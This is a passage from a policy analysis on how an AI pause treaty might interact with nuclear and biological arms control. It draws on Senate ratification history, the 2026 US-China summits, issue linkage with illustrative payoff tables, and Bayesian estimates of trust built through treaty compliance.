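But other explanations are at least as convincing. In April 1998, between the two votes, the Senate approved the expansion of NATO by 80 votes to 19, so Clinton could evidently still win a two-thirds majority for a treaty with Republican support. The CWC was also easier to accept than the test ban. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons, and the chemical industry lobbied for the treaty because it feared losing exports if the United States stayed out. Opponents of the test ban doubted that the United States could detect very small explosions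 elsewhere or keep its own warheads reliable without testing them. Relations between Clinton and the Republicans had also deteriorated after the House impeached him in December 1998.

### New START and the test ban after 2010

The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with support from 13 Republicans. President Obama had promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The Senate also required him to seek talks with Russia about short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover.

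Four days before approving New START, the Senate voted to let gay Americans serve openly in the armed forces. Republican Senator Bob Corker had warned that bringing up such contentious measures could endanger the treaty, but he voted for it anyway. His warning may have been a bargaining tactic, so similar warnings about an AI treaty would not prove that a nuclear treaty was at risk.

In April 2009, Obama promised to pursue approval of the test ban "immediately and aggressively", but he never brought it to a vote. New START had taken up much of the time that officials and senators could give to arms control, but the November 2010 election is a simpler explanation. From January 2011, Democrats and their independent allies held only 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and ten of the 13 Republicans who had supported New START remained. If all 63 had voted for the test ban, it would still have fallen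 four votes short of the 67 needed.

The success of New START did not make other treaties noticeably easier to approve. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the required two-thirds. The convention was largely based on existing American law and required no weapons cuts. Its defeat suggests that many Republicans had become more hostile to treaties in general.

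Neither model explains these votes well. The number of seats each party held and the content of each treaty mattered more than how recently the Senate had approved another one. Still, presidents made concessions to win approval, and those concessions affected later arms control. If a president won votes for an AI treaty by promising new nuclear weapons, the promise could make a later agreement on warheads harder to reach, even if the AI treaty succeeded.

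### Agreements that states sign but do not ratify

At a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues used Uppsala University's database of 128 arms control agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, they report gaps of 28 per cent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty.

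The gap had no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification methods in an agreement, its procedures for handling disputes, or whether it had more than two parties. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the likely cause. They base this on earlier research and individual cases, because their own data cannot show it. The data also cannot show that strict inspections are politically easy to accept, because a government that finds an agreement too intrusive may refuse to sign it, so it would never appear in the gap.

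Delay is itself risky because a new government may reject a treaty that its predecessor signed. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after the United States signed it. If an AI treaty took as long, a nuclear treaty might have to wait behind it, and an election could remove the support for both.

A president can avoid a Senate vote by making a political agreement instead of a treaty. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was such an agreement, and President Trump left it in 2018 without needing anyone's approval. Handling an AI pause this way would save Senate votes for a nuclear treaty, but the next president might leave the AI agreement.

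China and the United States both signed the test ban in 1996, and neither has ratified it. China's leaders do not face a hostile legislature, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute Chinese delays to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies.

### The summits between Trump and Xi in 2026

Meetings between the American and Chinese presidents in 2026 offer some early evidence of whether AI displaces other weapons from the agenda. Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen in November. A fourth meeting was due in Miami in December. In Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year. The time a leader gives to one country can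 therefore increase, and additional meetings can make room for a new subject.

The September visit produced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents the governments would report through the channel or how much they would tell each other.

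Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. His prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), describes the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the governments to compare how they test powerful models before release and how they keep them under human control. He also confirmed the incident channel. None of these terms limits training or provides for inspections.

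After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC about a further understanding on military AI, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

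The leaders added nuclear arms control to their agenda late in the year. Before the May summit, China had refused to discuss the size of its arsenal. In September, Trump publicly called for three-way talks with Russia and China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the United States and China were continuing military talks, though these may not have covered arms control. Kang describes the Shenzhen meeting with Putin as the leaders' first talks on nuclear arms control since New START expired, which suggests that Trump and Xi held none in May or September.

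Höller (2026) writes in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* that the American push to discuss nuclear cuts in Shenzhen surprised many observers. American officials added the subject two months after the governments agreed to the AI dialogue, and did not drop it to make room for AI.

AI does not seem to have prompted the addition either. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp* reports that Trump hoped three-way talks would break up the partnership between China and Russia. He brought no concrete plan for nuclear cuts, and the three leaders said almost nothing about AI. Trump and Xi dealt with AI in a separate meeting.

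Biological weapons were apparently not on the agenda. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) mentions neither biological weapons nor AI, and the terms Bessent set out for the AI dialogue also omit biological weapons. Trump does not appear to have pursued his 2025 proposal for AI verification of the BWC at these meetings. There is no sign that either government had planned to raise biological weapons, so nothing suggests that AI displaced the subject.

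The three-way meeting in Shenzhen lasted about 80 minutes. If the time had been divided equally, each leader would have had less than seven minutes for each of the declaration's four points, even without interpreters, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. Kang reports that Taiwan's government had expected Ukraine and Iran to take priority and doubted that the leaders had enough time for substantive agreements.

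Trade was a stronger competitor for attention. According to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), it was likely to be high on the Shenzhen agenda because a tariff truce was due to expire in January. Bessent was responsible for much of the work on both trade and AI, whereas State Department officials handle most arms control. The modest AI talks of 2026 may therefore have taken more time from trade than from nuclear weapons. A pause treaty would need arms control lawyers and verification specialists, so it would compete more directly with nuclear talks.

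Experts disagreed about how much more the relationship could support. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit, according to VOA. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. McGuire's view resembles the fixed-stock model, while Sisson's resembles the model in which success replenishes the stock. The promise of a nuclear dialogue in November shows that the September results were not quite the limit. But it required little of either government, so it does not show that they could manage an AI pause and a nuclear treaty together.

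Even the incident channel might need new laws. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. A treaty would need much more from Congress. Trump travelled to Shenzhen two weeks after his party lost heavily in the midterm elections, and he would probably need many Democratic votes for any arms treaty, whether it covered AI or warheads.

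### Whether alarm about AI helps

Some supporters of an AI pause expect it to bring more attention to nuclear and biological risks. Warnings about AI often describe a model that helps someone create a pathogen or an automated system that contributes to a nuclear launch. Politicians who take these warnings seriously might also want better controls on laboratories and weapons.

Two US administrations that disagreed about much of AI policy have already used it to promote the same biosecurity measure, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan that July also called for screening.

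The benefit has been smaller for biological arms control. Delegates at the BWC Working Group's August session heard a warning about AI-designed viruses but still argued about export licences. Trump's interest in using AI to verify compliance with the convention gave it rare attention from a president, but no plan followed.

Governments' attention to nuclear risk has also been selective. They have discussed keeping people in charge of launch decisions, which requires no cuts in weapons. The incident channel could still help in an emergency. Sisson told VOA that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Quick notice would make an accidental war less likely but would not limit either country's arsenal.

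A successful AI treaty might reduce public concern about other dangers. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how Americans' concern about nuclear war faded after the partial test ban of 1963 moved American and Soviet tests underground. The share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1964, although both arsenals were still growing. Boyer gave several reasons, including the Vietnam War and the treaty itself, which he argued made the danger seem smaller than it was.

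Governments nevertheless concluded the NPT in 1968 and the BWC in 1972, when the public was paying much less attention to nuclear weapons. Diplomats can evidently make progress without public alarm if their leaders support them. Concrete measures such as DNA screening may depend more on timing. Their supporters would have the best chance of passing them while legislators were still worried about AI and had a bill that could include them.

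## Bargaining links between AI, nuclear and biological issues

Issue linkage makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement or conduct on another. For example, the United States might pause AI development if China accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal. A leader who lacks domestic support for an AI treaty might gain some by winning a concession on another issue. Linkage can produce treaties that neither side would sign separately, but it can also let a dispute over Taiwan or Ukraine stop negotiations on another issue.

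### Trades that make agreement possible

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained how linking issues can help countries reach agreement in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Some agreements would create large benefits overall but leave one country worse off. The country that gains could pay the other in cash, but such payments are hard to defend to voters. It can instead compensate the other country with a concession on a second issue.

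To use invented numbers, suppose an AI pause would leave the United States 1 unit worse off, because American companies would give up part of their lead, and China 3 units better off. Nuclear limits would leave the United States 3 units better off and China 1 unit worse off, because China would have to stop expanding its arsenal.

| Agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI pause | −1 | +3 |
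| Nuclear limits | +3 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

Each agreement fails alone because one side would lose by signing it, but signing both would leave each side 2 units better off. The package works as long as each government gains more on one issue than it loses on the other. China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts first suggests that it would put its loss well above 1 unit. If the loss were 4 units, the package would leave China 1 unit worse off, and it would refuse.

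The example also treats each country as a single bargainer. In practice, AI companies would bear much of the burden on the American side while the armed forces would receive much of the benefit, so the companies might still lobby against the package.

Negotiators can link issues that are otherwise unrelated. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical links, which negotiators make only for leverage, from substantive links, which rest on a shared understanding that one problem affects another. He thought substantive links were a firmer basis for lasting cooperation. Trading an AI pause for a limit on warheads would be mostly tactical. The use of AI in nuclear command systems is a substantive link, because a faulty AI warning could contribute to a nuclear launch.

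Some statistical evidence suggests that linking issues helps negotiators reach agreement. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that an offer of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. But governments discussing an alliance usually want to be on the same side, so the finding may not apply to rivals discussing their most important weapons.

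### Why a package can be fragile

Suppose that each agreement has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in any year, that the breaks are independent, and that a break in either ends both. The pair survives a year with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and ten years with probability 0.81^10, or about 12 per cent. A single agreement would survive ten years with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If the two were not linked, the chance that at least one would still be in force after ten years would be about 58 per cent.

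The effect of linking the agreements depends on how often a breakdown in one spreads to the other and on whether the link changes how governments behave. A government that could lose both agreements might be more careful to keep each one.

| Link between the agreements | Yearly chance that each breaks | Chance that a given agreement survives ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% |
| Half of all breaks end the other agreement too | 10% | 24% |
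| Every break ends both | 10% | 12% |
| Every break ends both, but governments take more care | 5% | 36% |

Linkage would therefore have to cut the yearly risk roughly in half to make up for the added exposure. This calculation assumes that the two agreements would fail independently. If the same crisis would break both anyway, linking them adds no risk, and the pair has the same 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years as one agreement alone. A war over Taiwan would probably be such a crisis.

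The trade in the first example makes full linkage likely. If the nuclear limits collapsed, the AI pause alone would make the United States 1 unit worse off, so it would have a reason to leave the pause as well. Such a package may still be worth signing, because neither agreement could exist without the other and a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten years is better than none. Linkage is harder to justify when a nuclear agreement could succeed by itself. If the United States and Russia were ready to replace New START, tying the new treaty to an AI pause would expose it to disputes about chips and data centres.

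### The agreements of 1972

Governments completed three arms control agreements within seven weeks in the spring of 1972. They began signing the BWC on 10 April. On 26 May, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I): the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and a five-year freeze on missile launchers.

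The two nuclear agreements were a trade. Soviet negotiators had wanted to limit only missile defences, while the Americans also wanted to limit offensive missiles, which the Soviet Union was building in large numbers. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would settle both together. American negotiators later said that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if a fuller agreement on offensive weapons did not follow within five years.

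The 1972 freeze on missile launchers expired in October 1977 without a follow-on agreement, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002. Both governments had chosen to keep observing the freeze, and each still saw some value in limiting the other's defences. One of two linked agreements can therefore outlast the other when both sides still benefit from it, so it may be too pessimistic to assume that the end of one always ends both.

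No comparable trade seems to have produced the BWC. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return, because his advisers thought these weapons added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to a treaty was that the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. Britain had proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately. The Soviet Union agreed to this on 30 March 1971, and a text was ready within months. James Sebenius's *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) explains more generally how removing an issue can make agreement possible, just as adding one can.

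Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, explains the timing better than a bargain linking biological and nuclear weapons does. The Soviet Union changed its position on the opening day of a Communist Party congress at which Brezhnev presented a programme for better relations with the West. The compromise on missiles was announced seven weeks later. If both followed from the same political decision, the 1972 agreements are weak evidence that an AI agreement would cause progress on nuclear or biological weapons. They give more support to the view that all three could advance together if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

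Nixon also tried, with limited success, to use the nuclear talks to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. In May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, he ordered the mining of North Vietnamese ports. Soviet leaders kept the invitation open because they wanted the arms agreements enough to set aside a dispute over an ally.

Another link delayed the BWC in the US Senate after its signature. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee would not act on it until the government settled whether the older Geneva Protocol banned tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam. The Senate approved both treaties in December 1974, more than two years after Nixon submitted the BWC.

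### The price of extending the NPT

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Egypt and other Arab states were reluctant because Israel had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. The United States, Russia and Britain therefore sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

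Twenty years later, the dispute over that zone prevented the 2015 review conference from agreeing on a final document. The trade had made the NPT permanent, which was worth far more than that document, but it had also created a recurring argument at the treaty's meetings. If states without advanced AI joined a pause in return for a promise about nuclear disarmament, they might raise that promise at every later meeting of the AI body.

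### The US-China statement of November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that governments should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons in 2022, but China had not.

China had suspended its nuclear arms control consultations with the United States four months earlier. Discussing AI therefore let the two leaders say something about nuclear weapons while those consultations were suspended. The subject was easier because it did not require China to reveal how many warheads it had or explain why it was building more. Officials from the two countries had also held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

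The statement is an example of substantive linkage because a single sentence dealt with both AI and nuclear weapons. There is no sign that either side made a concession elsewhere in exchange for it. The statement did not reopen the arms control consultations. An AI agreement may therefore produce useful commitments where AI and nuclear weapons overlap without making China more willing to discuss the size of its arsenal.

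### The suspensions of 2023 and 2024

President Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, almost a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He accused the United States and its allies of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack bases used by Russian long-range bombers. He said it would be absurd to let American inspectors visit such bases under these conditions. He also wanted future talks to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld data on its own forces.

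Russia linked New START to the war in Ukraine but did not end all nuclear cooperation with the United States. Its foreign ministry promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Russia gave up the most intrusive duties first, such as inspections, and a pause regime would depend heavily on duties of that kind. A government that suspended inspections of its data centres could still claim to be observing the training limit, but other governments would find it hard to check that claim.

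China announced its own suspension on 17 July 2024. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had seriously damaged the political atmosphere for arms control consultations. He offered to keep communicating if the United States respected China's core interests. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued, and argued that this made both countries less safe.

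Both governments may have had reasons beyond the ones they stated. Russia had already refused in August 2022 to resume New START inspections after the pandemic, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. China may have already wanted to avoid another round of consultations. A government that sees little benefit in an agreement can use linkage as an excuse to leave it.

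An AI treaty between the United States and China would be vulnerable to the same dispute over Taiwan, perhaps more so because of the island's chip factories. Beijing could suspend AI inspections after a US arms sale to Taiwan. If the United States had linked the AI treaty to nuclear limits, it might respond by suspending those limits too.

### How one state can hold up a forum

Consensus rules reassure powerful states that a majority cannot bind them against their will, but also let any member block a decision for its own reasons.

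Talks in November 2026 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention, are a recent example. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Rand recommended the CCW's group of governmental experts as the model for separate AI talks. The group had made some progress since she wrote, adopting a report in September 2026 with a working description of autonomous weapons and a list of measures to keep them under responsible human command. The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was then to decide what the experts should do with the report.

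Governments arrived with incompatible plans. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted a draft in 2027. The United States preferred a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

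On 29 October, 163 states voted for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, with five against and nine abstentions. The five were Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so it could not adopt a negotiating mandate on the strength of that vote.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral observer. He says Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day. By Friday afternoon, delegates were considering a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step. By about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate,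 by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions.

The adopted decision requires the experts to work by consensus on an instrument whose legal nature remains open. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when they may recommend a binding protocol, again by consensus. 日本時事新聞 notes that the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and that its final document does not name the states responsible. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disputes had also prevented a review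 of how states were carrying out the convention. She still called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement".

CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States and Israel as well as Russia. On the opening day, Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) had reported that Washington was expected to oppose binding talks. But in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, diplomats say that Russia deliberately obstructed the meeting while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. China said it was open to a new protocol, although it had abstained in October.

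None of these accounts mentions a Russian demand on another subject, so the episode is an example of obstruction rather than proven linkage. But a veto makes linkage easier, because a state whose consent everyone needs can ask for something in return. This happened at the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. In 1995 it agreed to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. From 1999, China insisted on parallel negotiations about weapons in space, which the United States refused. China relaxed this condition in 2003, but the delay had allowed other disagreements to develop. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009 because a ban would preserve India's larger capacity to build weapons.

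When a subject is blocked in one forum, governments can take it to another. They negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, and in 1996, after India blocked the nuclear test ban at the Conference on Disarmament, supporters had the General Assembly adopt it by majority. Changing forums can produce a treaty, but it cannot make the objecting states join. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would leave two of the main developers free to continue, and an AI pause without the main AI-developing states would be close to useless.

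Obstruction in one forum can also take time from another. Frederico Meyer, who spoke for Brazil at the Geneva talks, chairs the BWC Working Group, which is due to open its last session 16 days after the CCW conference ended. "Diplomats are very slow," he said in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both forums meet in Geneva and involve many of the same missions, so an all-night argument over one verb at the CCW probably leaves delegates less prepared for the BWC session.

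### What Russia could ask for

Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States but little of the computing power behind frontier AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth. Russia does not appear to have set terms for joining a pause regime, so the demands discussed here are inferences from its interests and past behaviour.

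The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows how a state in this position can get more in return for joining a treaty. The protocol could take effect only after industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 had ratified it. When the United States withdrew in 2001, that threshold could no longer be met without Russia, which had produced about 17 per cent. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin said that this would improve his government's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn.

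Russia would have less leverage over an AI pause, since neither Scher and colleagues' draft nor Finke's cap needs its ratification to take effect. Russia would matter mainly if it offered a refuge for smuggled chips or for researchers who had left countries where their work was illegal. The draft's last resort, a military strike on AI hardware, would be extremely dangerous against a state with thousands of nuclear weapons. Russia could also veto any UN sanctions.

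Russia would most likely ask for relief from export controls, since it has trouble buying advanced chips. The draft already offers something similar by allowing members with monitored facilities to buy chips. Such a trade could stay within the AI treaty and out of nuclear talks.

Russia might instead demand limits on American missile defences, particularly the Golden Dome system that Trump announced in 2025, or on British and French nuclear forces. Ryabkov's call in November for a very broad nuclear agreement is consistent with such demands. If Washington accepted limits on missile defence to bring Russia into an AI pause, nuclear arms control would benefit as well. But Washington has resisted such limits since it left the ABM Treaty, and Britain and France would not want others to bargain over their weapons.

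Russia could also demand a biological weapons investigation as a condition for accepting AI inspectors. In 2022 it accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine and asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with Russia. Reviving the request would bring one of the BWC's most bitter disputes into the AI talks.

Russia's most damaging demand would probably be about Ukraine, such as lifting all sanctions or recognizing Russia's territorial claims. Ukraine and many European governments would have strong reasons to refuse, and an AI agreement that depended on their consent might be delayed for years. The United States and China could avoid this delay by starting without Russia, though they would then have to watch for chips crossing its borders.

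## Precedent and trust between regimes

Treaties can affect one another even when negotiators don't link them. If American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's data centres for several years, both governments would learn whether they could admit foreigners to sensitive sites without serious harm. Their officials would gain experience of inspections and get to know one another, and each government would have new evidence about whether the other keeps its word. All of this could help or hinder nuclear and biological agreements.

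Governments have sometimes set a precedent on purpose. In December 1967, while negotiators were arguing about inspections under the future NPT, President Johnson offered to open American reactors to international inspectors, although the treaty would not require it. A press report that month, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, put the number of reactors at more than 80. Other countries had complained that inspections would burden only states without nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers later signed voluntary safeguards agreements to encourage wider acceptance of inspections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), but none gave the IAEA nearly as much access as it has elsewhere.

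If an AI pause put inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, the strongest states would themselves be accepting the most intrusive inspections. Governments that reject the Additional Protocol as unfair would then lose part of their argument, though they could still say that nobody inspects the nuclear powers' warheads under the NPT.

Experience and contacts can survive a long political freeze. From 1976, seismologists from rival countries met in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts to test ways of detecting nuclear explosions. Daley notes that they worked for two decades and that negotiators then used their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But inspectors gain little experience from inspection rights that nobody uses. Leklem and Maheshwari found that governments tend not to request a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected state, and no state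 has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically. If that worked, nuclear and chemical negotiators could copy it.

### How a record of compliance changes belief

Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is honest, meaning that it intends to keep an AI agreement. An honest government has a 0.95 probability of getting through the first few years without a detected breach. The remaining 0.05 allows for accidents and false alarms. A cheat has a 0.5 probability of getting through the same years undetected. If the years pass quietly, Bayes' rule gives the new belief that China is honest:

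(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 66 per cent

If inspectors detect a breach, the belief becomes:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent

Success therefore raises trust by about 16 percentage points, while failure lowers it by 41. After a breach, trust would need four more quiet periods of the same length to rise back above 50 per cent.

A breach is also less likely than a quiet period in this example, and the possible rise and fall in the officials' belief that China is honest cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. On average, that belief will rise to about 63 per cent if China is honest and fall to about 37 per cent if it is a cheat. People who expect an AI treaty to build trust are therefore assuming that the rival is more likely to be honest than officials now think.

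The value of a quiet period depends on the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Belief after quiet years | Belief after a detected breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |

With weak verification, years without a scandal are hardly evidence of anything. Members of the BWC are roughly in this position.

Officials would then have to decide how well China's conduct on AI predicts its conduct on warheads or in laboratories. Suppose they see a 30 per cent chance that China is equally honest in both fields, and a 70 per cent chance that its conduct in one is no evidence about the other. If they also began with a 50 per cent belief that China was honest about warheads, quiet years under the AI agreement would raise that belief to only 55 per cent, and a breach would lower it to 38 per cent.

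The 30 per cent figure is invented, and it could reasonably be higher or lower. A large secret AI project would probably need approval from the same leaders who control the nuclear arsenal, so discovering one should also affect how far other states trust them on nuclear weapons. But a government may keep only the promises that others can check. In that case, a clean record under chip inspections would suggest that China would respect a limit on missiles, which other states can count. It would be much weaker evidence about a laboratory whose purpose inspectors cannot establish.

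### The 1963 test ban and the NPT

The Soviet Union's breach of an informal moratorium on nuclear tests affected the negotiations that led to the partial test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had observed the moratorium since 1958, but in August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was testing again. For years afterwards the United States refused to suspend underground tests without a formal agreement, according to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968).

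The United States and the Soviet Union argued repeatedly over how many inspections a year a complete test ban would need before reaching their familiar positions of seven and three. Washington first insisted on 12 to 20. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, then mentioned eight to ten to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets believed Dean had said two to four. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean pointed out that the conversations had been informal and without an interpreter. Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962 as a political concession, since he thought inspections unnecessary and feared espionage. Kennedy promised precautions against spying during travel to the sites, and by April 1963 the American demand had fallen to seven.

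Khrushchev refused to accept any inspections when the final talks opened in July, according to the State Department, though the arms control agency's history dates this refusal to after the signing. The two sides instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They reached an agreement without resolving their distrust, so the treaty set no precedent for intrusive inspections.

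Better detection technology did not settle the argument over inspections. By July 1965 the American arms control agency calculated that three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. The American military chiefs still objected that the Soviet Union could hold small tests that would not look suspicious enough to prompt an inspection request. Soviet diplomats had already rejected technical talks that spring because they considered the obstacles political.

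The NPT followed in 1968. In a speech quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Kennedy had predicted that a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with "the further spread of nuclear arms". He told his envoy to stress this link in Moscow, but Khrushchev and his foreign minister showed no interest and the envoy dropped the subject. American officials had already begun exploring a non-proliferation agreement in December 1962, before the test ban existed.

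*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces the decisive agreement behind the NPT to a week of talks in a New York hotel in September 1966. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. It accepted NATO's existing arrangements for American weapons in Europe in return for guarantees that West Germany would not control any in peacetime. This bargain owed little to the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test in 1964 had also given Moscow and Washington strong reasons to reduce the nuclear danger. The test ban probably helped by showing that the two governments could conclude an agreement.

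Both sides also detected what looked like breaches of the test ban while they were negotiating the NPT. Underground explosions sometimes released radioactive material that drifted across borders, which the test ban prohibited. When American aircraft and stations picked up debris from a Soviet test in January 1965, Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador but acknowledged that it might have been an accident. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), an American official described a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep such incidents quiet.

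A breach lowers trust less when an honest government could easily have committed it. If an honest government had a 40 per cent chance of committing a breach and a cheating one had a 50 per cent chance, the breach would lower an observer's confidence that the government was honest only from 50 to 44 per cent. An AI agreement would also produce ambiguous cases, such as a company miscounting its chips. Officials who treated every such case as proof of cheating could damage trust that the nuclear talks also depend on.

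### Iraq and stronger safeguards

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared and found nothing seriously wrong. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they soon discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at the Tuwaitha research centre, close to buildings that IAEA inspectors had visited. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment.

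The IAEA changed its methods over the next six years. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared places. It also made more use of national intelligence and, later, of swabs that pick up tiny traces of enriched uranium. Measures that needed new legal powers went into the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. More than 140 states have since brought it into force.

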